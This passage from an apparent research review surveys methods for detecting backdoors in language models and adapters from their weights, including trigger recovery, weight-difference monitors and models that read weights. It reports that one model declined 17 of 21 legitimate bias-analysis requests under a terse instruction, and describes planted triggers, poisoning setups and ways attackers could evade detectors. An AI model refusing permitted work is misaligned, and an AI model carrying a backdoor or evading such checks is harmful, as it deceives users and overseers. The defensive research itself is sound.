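*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested how well a similar detector carries over to other models. The adapters were meant to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a language model. After training with 25 poisoned examples, 4.2% of the training set, an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model called every malicious test prompt harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The detector measured the norm of the weight difference in each adapted matrix,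 adjusted for the matrix's size, and calculated how much these norms varied across the adapter. Its AUC on 34 adapters was 1.00.

For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed affected the norms more than the number of poisoned examples did. This test is the clearest comparison of model sizes within one family, but it rests on 19 poisoned adapters and only four clean ones. A standard formula gives the 0.65 a standard error of about 0.14, so the detector could be anywhere from useless to fairly good at this size.

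The same statistic had an AUC of just 0.56 on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. That model is smaller than the Qwen model where the statistic had worked perfectly, so size wasn't the only obstacle. The average of the norms had an AUC of 1.00 on the Llama model, but the test used only six adapters. A statistic with no predictive value would separate six adapters perfectly by chance at least one time in 20, and several statistics were tried.

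The right threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. The statistic still separated clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8 and 32, but the threshold chosen at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and choose a threshold to match, but needs known clean adapters of that rank for calibration. The study's probe-based detector, by contrast, worked on the larger Qwen model without adjustment.

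### Recovering part of the trigger

These static detectors all give a verdict or a score without identifying the trigger. Khilar tried to read the trigger itself. The backdoored models answered questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. If the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user instead. The training data also contained decoy phrases, such as "Safety ledger:", that didn't change the models' behaviour, so a method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some phrases were special.

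The method assumes that if fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a word, the matrices that read that word must have changed in a way that affects it strongly. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar calculated

score(k) = average length of ΔW·x(k)

where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's matrix and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model, x(k) is the vector that represents the token when it reaches that layer, and the average is over the matrices that read the vector. For example, if ΔW has the rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0), a token with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.5 and one with (0, 1) scores 0.

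The embedding gives the right vector only for the first layer, since each block changes the vector. Khilar therefore ran the base model on every token after five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", and averaged the vectors that reached each layer. This step doesn't run the suspect, so it can be done once and reused for every suspect with the same base model.

Ranking tokens by these scores doesn't work. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the ranking comes from the base model. Fine-tuning tends to change the same directions whatever the new task is, and any token whose vector lies along those directions gets a high score.

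Khilar's solution was to compare each token's score with the scores the same token gets when both models are clean. Five clean models form ten pairs, which give an average and a standard deviation for every token:

z(k) = (score(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

Suppose one token scores 9.0, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score (z) is 0.4. If "ledger" scores 3.0, with a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its z is 8, so it ranks first despite its lower raw score. In a comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score recovered a trigger token every time and the raw score never did.

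The full method calculates z for the attention and MLP matrices in five early layers, takes each token's highest value and returns the highest-scoring token with at least three letters. Khilar fixed the scoring method before testing it on new trigger phrases. The method returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2 medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It also succeeded on six backdoors in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which Khilar reports separately because that model had learned the main task poorly.

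The recovered word is much more useful than a suspicion score because an investigator can try phrases containing it or delete it from incoming prompts. On six backdoored models, deleting the word cut the attack's average success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. The method needs no poisoned examples, only the base model and six clean fine-tuned models, which can have been trained for a different task.

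The 14 successes cover only six different phrases, because Khilar trained several models on each phrase. All the models learned the same artificial task, and one training prompt in eight contained the trigger. None had more than half a billion parameters. In an early test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. Khilar never tried the standardised score at that size.

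As the section on theorems mentioned, an attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it.

### A trace of the backdoor or its mechanism

Khilar also tested whether the backdoor depended on the weights that revealed the trigger. If it did, restoring the base model's values for every weight the method had read should have disabled it. With those values restored, the backdoor still succeeded on 97% of prompts containing the trigger.

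The method had therefore found a correlate of the backdoor, not its mechanism. Further tests suggested that the mechanism was spread redundantly over the early layers. Restoring four consecutive layers never stopped the backdoor, and in three models Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers. Conversely, one Qwen model still gave its trigger as the top token after its backdoor had stopped working.

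The poisoned prompt-injection detectors showed a similar mismatch. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that the weight difference grew most in the MLPs' gate matrices. But when the study replaced activations inside the model to see which matrices mattered, the strongest effect came from the down-projection matrices, which shrink the MLP's vector again. Replacing activations there cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%, while doing so at the gate matrices cut it to 10%.

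A correlate is good enough for raising an alarm or suggesting a word to test, but it is a poor guide to repairing a model, and its disappearance doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

### Using weight differences to monitor a running model

*Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), uses weight differences to monitor a model while it runs. The method finds the main singular directions of the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, then measures how strongly the model's activations align with them. A prompt that produces an unusual value may have activated something the model learned in fine-tuning. According to Khilar, the method flagged 56% to 100% of the prompts that set off a backdoor, with false alarms on at most 1% of other prompts.

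This method avoids the hardest part of Khilar's task, which is working out the trigger in advance. The attacker supplies the trigger, and the monitor only has to detect that something unusual has happened. But the method needs permission to run the suspect model (level 5), so it can't show that a model is safe before use. It also needs calibration data, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that it can detect only behaviours that appear in those data.

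Both methods benefit from a reference model. When *Watch the Weights* did not subtract the base model, its results varied widely from one model to another, and Khilar's raw scores mostly reflected the base model.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Models can also develop something like a backdoor by accident. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them, and someone who discovers this can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural Trojans. These weaknesses caused many false alarms in TrojAI, because a trigger search can find a small pattern that reliably fools a model even though nobody planted it.

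A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts wrote a program, Ex-Ray, to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. It compares the features that a suspected trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes involved. If they largely coincide, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. This made one existing detector 17% to 41% more accurate. Discarding natural triggers was right for a competition about sabotage, but either kind might harm a user.

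"Clean" in these experiments therefore means only that nobody planted a backdoor. The TrojAI testers also tried to make their models accurate and hard to fool, so that ordinary errors wouldn't be mistaken for backdoors. Models from a public site haven't gone through this selection, so a detector may well raise more false alarms on them than it did in the competition.

Planted backdoors are also easier to find from weights because they usually connect a fixed trigger to a fixed kind of response, and the attacker adds them through a distinct set of examples. This is why Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected one dominant direction. Even so, when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned, the strongest direction in one matrix seldom pointed to the word the backdoor was meant to produce. By contrast, a tendency to flatter users or hide mistakes could come from many different examples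 throughout training. It might have no fixed trigger, and there is no reason to expect it to be concentrated in one direction.

Comparing a model with its parent may not reveal such a tendency either. Subtracting the parent's weights isolates what changed in fine-tuning, which is useful if the parent is trustworthy and someone tampered with the copy. But if the parent learned the behaviour in its original training, both models have the weights responsible for it, and the subtraction cancels them out.

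## Language models set to read weights

The static detectors in the previous section return a score or, at best, one word of a trigger. An auditor would rather ask what a model has learned to do and get an answer in plain language. Researchers have tried to get such answers by training a language model to read weights or by giving the weights to a general-purpose language model.

### A model that describes its own fine-tuning

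*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, a way to make fine-tuned models describe how they differ from their base model. The method starts with thousands of copies of one base model, each fine-tuned in a known way. In the main experiment, each copy was trained to mention a particular topic only after a secret code. For example, one copy mentioned the NBA in its answers if the prompt began with "Your SEP code is 432".

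The researchers then trained a single LoRA adapter to bring the topics out. They attached it to each copy in turn, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted the adapter, but not the copy, to make the right answer more likely. The model that answers has the weights

W + ΔW + A

where W is the base model, ΔW is the copy's weight difference and A is the adapter. A is the same for every copy, so it can't contain the answer for any particular one. That information has to come from ΔW.

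After training on 4,660 copies, Goel and colleagues tested the adapter on 100 new ones with different topics. A language model graded the answers on a five-point scale:

| Trigger in the test models | Asking the model directly | Asking it 20 ordinary questions | Asking with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code at the start, as in training | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Invisible character at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
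| Invisible character anywhere | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

The adapter identified the topic about as well as an auditor could by asking 20 questions with the correct trigger, but it did not identify the trigger itself. It worked on adapters of higher rank than those it was trained on. Its scores dropped for a Qwen model with all its weights fine-tuned, but stayed high for a similar Gemma model.

In a second experiment, each copy was trained on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, and a new adapter was trained to recover the headline. This worked better than asking the model to write a story and summarising the result. But an adapter trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for headlines, and vice versa, so an auditor would need to know in advance what kind of change to look for. Every test model in the first experiment had a hidden topic, so the scores don't measure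 how often the method would report one in a model that had none.

The method needs the base model, thousands of labelled copies and permission to run the suspect model (level 5). It isn't static analysis, because the suspect produces the answer. An attacker who expected this test might be able to train a model to give wrong answers, much as Khilar trained models to hide their triggers from a weight statistic.

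### Teaching a model to multiply

Kabra and colleagues used one model to read the weights of another, without a reference model. They gave the reader, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the weights of tiny transformers that sort four-token inputs into ten classes. A learned conversion turns each row of a weight matrix, usually eight numbers, into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the size the reader uses for a token, and adds a label vector that identifies the matrix. The reader receives these vectors in sequence, as if they were tokens, followed by a question.

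The reader model first had to learn the dot product, the basic step in multiplying by a matrix. On a test of picking the largest of ten dot products, its accuracy stayed around 10%, chance level, for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. Without the label vectors, it couldn't distinguish weights from activations, so it never learned the task.

Kabra and colleagues then had the reader compute a whole MLP in one step, and its accuracy plateaued at 45%. The cause was the residual connection. An MLP block outputs h + MLP(h), so its output resembles its input h. A classifier that uses only h, and not the MLP's weights, is right 45.1% of the time, and the reader had learned this shortcut.

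Dividing the work between the language model and ordinary code raised accuracy to 99% on transformers the model hadn't seen. The language model performs one matrix multiplication at a time, five for each forward pass of the small transformer, and the code applies the nonlinear function, the normalisation and the remaining steps. The language model therefore does only arithmetic that a calculator can do exactly. The result shows that a language model can take in weights accurately, which wasn't obvious, but it is weak evidence that the model understands what a network does.

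### Diagnosing backdoors from harmless defects

For the second half of the project, static analysis, Kabra and colleagues trained the reader to answer 17 questions about a network's weights. Some were simple, such as whether the MLP has dead neurons. Others were about how concentrated the singular values are, or whether some input has a shortcut to the output. The networks used to train the reader had deliberate defects but no backdoors. The defect closest to a backdoor was a token that pushed the network towards one class wherever it appeared.

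The test used 50 clean and 50 backdoored transformers, and combined the reader's answers to 13 questions into one suspicion score. The AUC of 0.93 mentioned earlier, with its 20% false alarms, applies to backdoors whose trigger comes first in the input. For a mixture of four types, the AUC was 0.81. This table compares the reader with two statistics on each type in the mixture:

| Type of backdoor | Norm of all weights | Statistic of the value and output matrices | Language model |
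|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to evade detectors | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, but much weaker | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

These transformers give their answer at the last position, so attention has to carry information about a trigger in the first position to the last. A backdoor with such a trigger therefore changes the value and output matrices. A backdoor with its trigger in the last position doesn't need this step and leaves those matrices mostly unchanged, so a statistic designed for them misses it. The language model is slightly worse than the statistic on the backdoors the statistic suits best but much better on the rest, which helps an auditor who doesn't know which attack to expect.

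The reader may not have to be a language model. A linear classifier applied to the reader's early layers gets an AUC of 0.88, which suggests that much of the reader's success comes from fairly simple weight statistics. Kabra and colleagues haven't tested whether a smaller classifier trained on the same defects would do as well. Starting from the reader that had learned to carry out forward passes lowered the overall AUC to 0.73. Results improved for triggers in the first position but got much worse for weak triggers.

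Size is the main obstacle. The target networks have about 2,000 parameters, and the number of artificial tokens grows with the parameter count. Kabra and colleagues expect this way of presenting weights to become impractical beyond a few million parameters.

### The MIT report

Models trained to read weights need thousands of example networks. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra can read small networks without such training. Given 17,253 weights from a network and no tools, it answered with 99% confidence that the network played Breakout. The MIT researchers also had Astra write and edit weights, and they call the whole activity weight-space programming.

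Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, whose objection to the word "natively" came up earlier, compared the report to a magician who does one trick by several methods, so that each performance seems to rule out the explanation for the last. The experiments that involved reading an existing network differ a great deal in what Astra could use:

| Task | Parameters | What Astra had besides the weights | Result |
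|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Nothing | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Nothing | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | A record of one failed attempt | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Name the language a character model learned | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Pick out the sycophantic language model | 270 million | Python | Failed |
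| The same | 270 million | Python and attention patterns on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |
| Make a language model better at maths | 800 million | Python and up to 50 forward passes | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The maths result, which got the most attention, came from running the model, so it isn't static analysis. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often got stuck repeating itself until it ran out of space, and Astra's edit mostly stopped this. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) got the same effect by changing an eighth as many weights, using a standard optimisation method that took a couple of minutes, compared with about eight hours for Astra.

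Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits the MIT researchers with publishing complete logs, which made this kind of checking possible, and separates the well-measured results from those that rest on a few answers. The car repair is well measured, since the network failed in all 256 attempts before Astra changed 3.5% of its weights and succeeded in all 1,024 afterward. A working edit is better evidence of understanding than a correct name, though this was one edit to one network.

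The best static result on a language model came from the character models. Takehi and colleagues removed the embedding and output layers, so Astra couldn't use the method of turning weights into tables of tokens. It still identified every attention head that copies earlier text, with no false positives, by multiplying weight matrices much as Elhage and colleagues had done. It was much less sure of the language, with a confidence of 0.48 to 0.62 in its choice among three candidates.

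The sycophancy test is closest to what a safety auditor needs. Astra had to identify which of two small Gemma models was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Working from the weights with Python, Astra failed in all four attempts. It succeeded on all three pairs once it could see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, but Maier points out that guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

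### What the input layer gives away

*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) showed that, with the right picture, it is fairly easy to tell from a network's 17,253 weights that it plays Breakout. The game board is a 10 × 10 grid with five input channels, which the prompt gave names such as "agent" and "moving objects". Each of the 500 inputs connects to 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the weights, or 93%, belong to a labelled square of the board. Three lines of Python calculate the norm of the 32 weights from each input and plot the results as a heatmap. In the Breakout heatmap, the agent's squares form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. The Pac-Man heatmap shows a maze.

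Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London explain that if no object ever appears on a square, that input is always zero, so training never changes its weights and they keep their small starting values. The heatmap therefore largely shows where objects appeared during training, much as a language model's embeddings can show which tokens it never saw. A reader who knows the game can use this record to guess the network's behaviour.

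The models do identify the game from the weights. In a three-day replication, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in 12 of 12 runs, but both did no better than guessing after Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix. This ability is recent. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks, whereas Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 right. Among models with public weights, Kimi-K3.1-Pro named 11 of 12 games correctly, but the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B was right in only 38% of its runs.

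To separate knowing the board from knowing the game, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that weren't in the MIT report and gave them to Astra three times each:

- **Whac-A-Mole.** The player walks to a mole and hits it with the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time, but thought the player caught moles by stepping on them.
- **A falling asteroid.** The asteroid has to dodge the bullets of a spaceship on the bottom row and hit the ship. Astra found the goal and the moving hazards but never realised that the ship fires them. It called the game Frogger every time.
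- **A shooter on the middle row.** "Up" and "down" fire at targets above and below. In one run, Astra noticed that these actions had strong weights although the player never leaves the row, and correctly inferred that they shoot. In the other two, it took the targets for things to catch.

An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for a shorter time, used only six of the nine holes. Astra found exactly those six, so it was clearly working from the weights, but it described the task as a treasure hunt. It was clearly better at locating things than at working out what they did, which matters more to an auditor.

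Goedecke concludes that a competent human researcher could match these results, and that Astra's unusual skill is doing the arithmetic in its head. According to a post cited by Goworek and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who worked out the modular addition network described earlier, similarly thought that Astra was surprisingly good at old-fashioned interpretability research and that nothing stranger was going on. This seems right for the evidence so far. The ability still matters, because the shortage of skilled people willing to inspect weights is one of the main limits on reading networks by hand.

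### Names supplied from memory

A language model that recognises a familiar kind of network can also fill in details that the weights don't contain. Ahmed tested this with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have a standard order. Outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. In the network Ahmed used for the main test, seven of the 100 units in the last hidden layer have weights of one sign to all the vehicle outputs and the opposite sign to all the animal outputs. The next most common pattern of signs appears in only three units, so the two groups stand out.

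Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 and renumbered the labels to match. The network worked as well as before. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together. But it named them as if they were still in the standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For example, it identified automobile and truck as deer and horse. A reader who followed the weights from the image to the output could have recognised vehicles at any position, so Claude evidently read the grouping from the weights but took the names from memory.

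This was a single run, but Claude made similar mistakes with other networks. It said that all three networks trained on photographs of fast food had learned CIFAR-10. It also mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier. It noticed that a "dark green" feature favoured output 4 and labelled that output "frog". The feature does respond to green, but output 4 stands for trees.

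Claude's local calculations were often very good. Two networks had been trained on KMNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten Japanese characters, which Ahmed had copied into the red, green and blue channels. Claude worked out that the images were greyscale, although the prompt described them as colour. A filter in the first layer has 3 × 3 weights for each of the three channels, or 27 weights, and the training software, PyTorch, starts each at a random value between −1/√27 and 1/√27, or ±0.192. If the channels are identical, training changes their weights by identical amounts, so the difference between corresponding weights in two channels stays the same and can't exceed 0.385. The largest differences in the two networks were 0.367 and 0.345, both within that limit.

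The argument is clever but not conclusive, because two of the fast-food networks also stayed just below the limit although their images were in colour. After deducing that the images showed light strokes on a dark background, Claude named MNIST, the more famous set of handwritten digits, with 80% to 85% confidence.

Ahmed gave Claude no calculator, and following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be beyond any reader, so the experiments don't establish the most Claude could do. They still give good reason to doubt that correctly naming a well-known dataset shows understanding of the weights. Changing the order of the labels is an easy way to check.

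### Networks that a language model wrote

The Breakout network that Astra wrote, in which only 815 of 20,486 weights are non-zero, was far easier to read than any of these. The two readers whose Python translations matched all its moves were Opus 5.5, which finished in about six minutes, and another session of Astra, which finished in about four.

Both readers also gave the same account of how the network works. Only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two track the direction of the ball, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing connects to the bricks, so they don't affect the network's output. This matches the plan Astra described when it wrote the weights.

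Astra built the network from units that act as switches. The weights into its second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000. A tanh unit outputs practically 1 for an input of 200 and practically −1 for an input of −200, so a simple "if" can describe the unit. A network trained on the game has a typical weight of 0.08, and tanh(0.08) is about 0.08. Its units' outputs are nearly always between these extremes, and their exact values matter.

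The translations also worked for networks that play badly. Opus 5.5 and Astra decompiled networks by three other writers, which scored 336, 14 and 1 points, compared with about 500 for Astra's network. Their translations made the same moves as the networks in every state tested, including the mistakes, so the readers could recover what a network does rather than just writing a sensible Breakout program.

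Success here does not show that language models can read trained networks, as Maier also stresses. For now, they can write and read back perfectly only networks that did not need training. The writer had turned a program into weights, and the reader turned the weights back into a program. Many tasks have no such program. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits, its three attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and the trained digit network gets 96.7%.

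### Access to weights or the means to compute

A reader's failure may be due to missing information or to an inability to calculate with the information it has. *Computation, not weight access* separated the two. Its authors trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain to predict death within a month. They planted an artificial relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that starts to rise when a laboratory value passes 6. GPT-6 Astra then had to write a short formula that imitates the network. The table shows how often the formula contained the planted relationship at half its true strength or more:

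| Weights in the network | Weights in the prompt, no tools | Weights and a calculator | Predictions and a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

(The "calculator" is a restricted form of Python. In the last column, Astra could use it to get the network's prediction for any patient but couldn't see the weights.)

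In small networks, Astra read the function and not just the pattern of numbers. The researchers reordered the hidden units of two networks and flipped the signs of half of them, which changes the file but not the predictions. Astra still found the same relationships at almost the same strengths.

Its unaided failures at 3,457 weights have a clear cause. Unable to do the full calculation, Astra worked out the network's slopes for one average patient and extended them in straight lines. Suppose the planted relationship adds

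1.6 · s(a) · s(b), with s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x−5)))

to the risk score, so that risk rises only when two laboratory values a and b are both high. At the midpoint a = b = 5, this term is 0.4 and its slope in each direction is also 0.4. Straight lines would predict an increase of 0.4 · 5 + 0.4 · 5 = 4 when both values reach 10. The true increase is 1.2, and a sum of straight lines can't express that the two values matter only in combination.

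With a calculator, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Having the weights made no measurable difference. One network had learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. With a calculator, Astra found this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. A short program that searched combinations of patient characteristics found nearly the same group in under a second, though its designers knew what form the answer would take.

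Auditors may still need the weights to find backdoors. The networks in this study have at most 20 inputs, their outputs change smoothly, and the planted relationships affect many ordinary patients, so a few thousand well-chosen queries reveal them. A language model with a secret trigger would pass similar questioning. The study also cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which Opus 5.5 named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 small radiotherapy-planning networks from the weights, and did worse with a limited number of queries and no tools. According to the study, the difference is probably due to the budget for computing and queries.

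The system instruction also affected the results. With a one-sentence instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair a biased group, often stating that the question had no unique answer. With a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none. Some reported failures to read weights could therefore be refusals rather than a lack of ability.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) measures what language models can read from weights with computing tools but no forward passes. Its ten tasks include finding induction heads in a transformer without its embeddings and working out from a weight difference what a model learned in fine-tuning. Before each test, the benchmark rotates or reorders the network's coordinates in ways that preserve its function, so remembering a published model doesn't help. It also monitors the language model's calculations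 and gives zero to any run that seems to include a forward pass.

| Reader | Average score on the reading tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.928 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.470 |

A score of 0.928 on static tasks is high, and it suggests that tools remove much of the difficulty seen in the experiments without them. The ranking is less reliable because there are only ten tasks, with one run per task for GPT-6.1 Sol and two for the Claude models. Across the whole benchmark, the monitor also stopped 11 of Opus 5.5's 77 runs and 7 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 38, and nobody has yet checked whether those runs broke the rules. Marasini and colleagues are still evaluating Claude Fable 5.1.

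The tasks also have definite answers that a method can look for, such as the location of a known kind of attention head. On a separate set of tasks, the reader had to judge whether a model lacked an ability or had it but couldn't use it because of a fault. The three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about what guessing would give.

### Looking for sabotage in language models

Goworek and colleagues gave the hardest version of the problem to Astra and Qwen3.8-27B. The readers could open files containing the weights of language models and adapters but could not run any code. They had to say which of two was poisoned or malicious:

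| What the reader had to find | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, two levels of effort | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | At chance |

(Some of Qwen's runs on the poisoned models ended without an answer and don't count here.)

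Someone guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right 17% of the time, so Astra's result on the second task is no evidence of skill. A guesser would get at least 23 out of 32 right only 1% of the time. But Goworek and colleagues made only two malicious and two harmless adapters and reused them in different pairs across the 32 trials. Astra may have detected some peculiarity of those four files. Its explanations mention the size of the changes in the later attention layers, but not lying or fraud.

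The two poisoned models had the same SUDO backdoor, and the results probably differ because the researchers trained the models differently. They trained the first separately from its clean counterpart, so the two files differ everywhere, and training on the rare tokens in the gibberish changed the embeddings in obvious ways. They made the second by training the clean model a little further, which is how an attacker would usually tamper with a downloaded model. For the second model, Astra mostly pointed to the output weights of the end-of-text token and concluded that the model had learned to stop early, when it had actually learned to write gibberish.

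When the trigger appeared, the backdoored adapters either inserted malicious links or refused all requests. In 64 attempts, Astra never identified the trigger or the behaviour. Goworek and colleagues expect tools to improve these results, and the WeightBench scores support that expectation, but Astra already had Python when it failed to recognise the sycophantic Gemma model.
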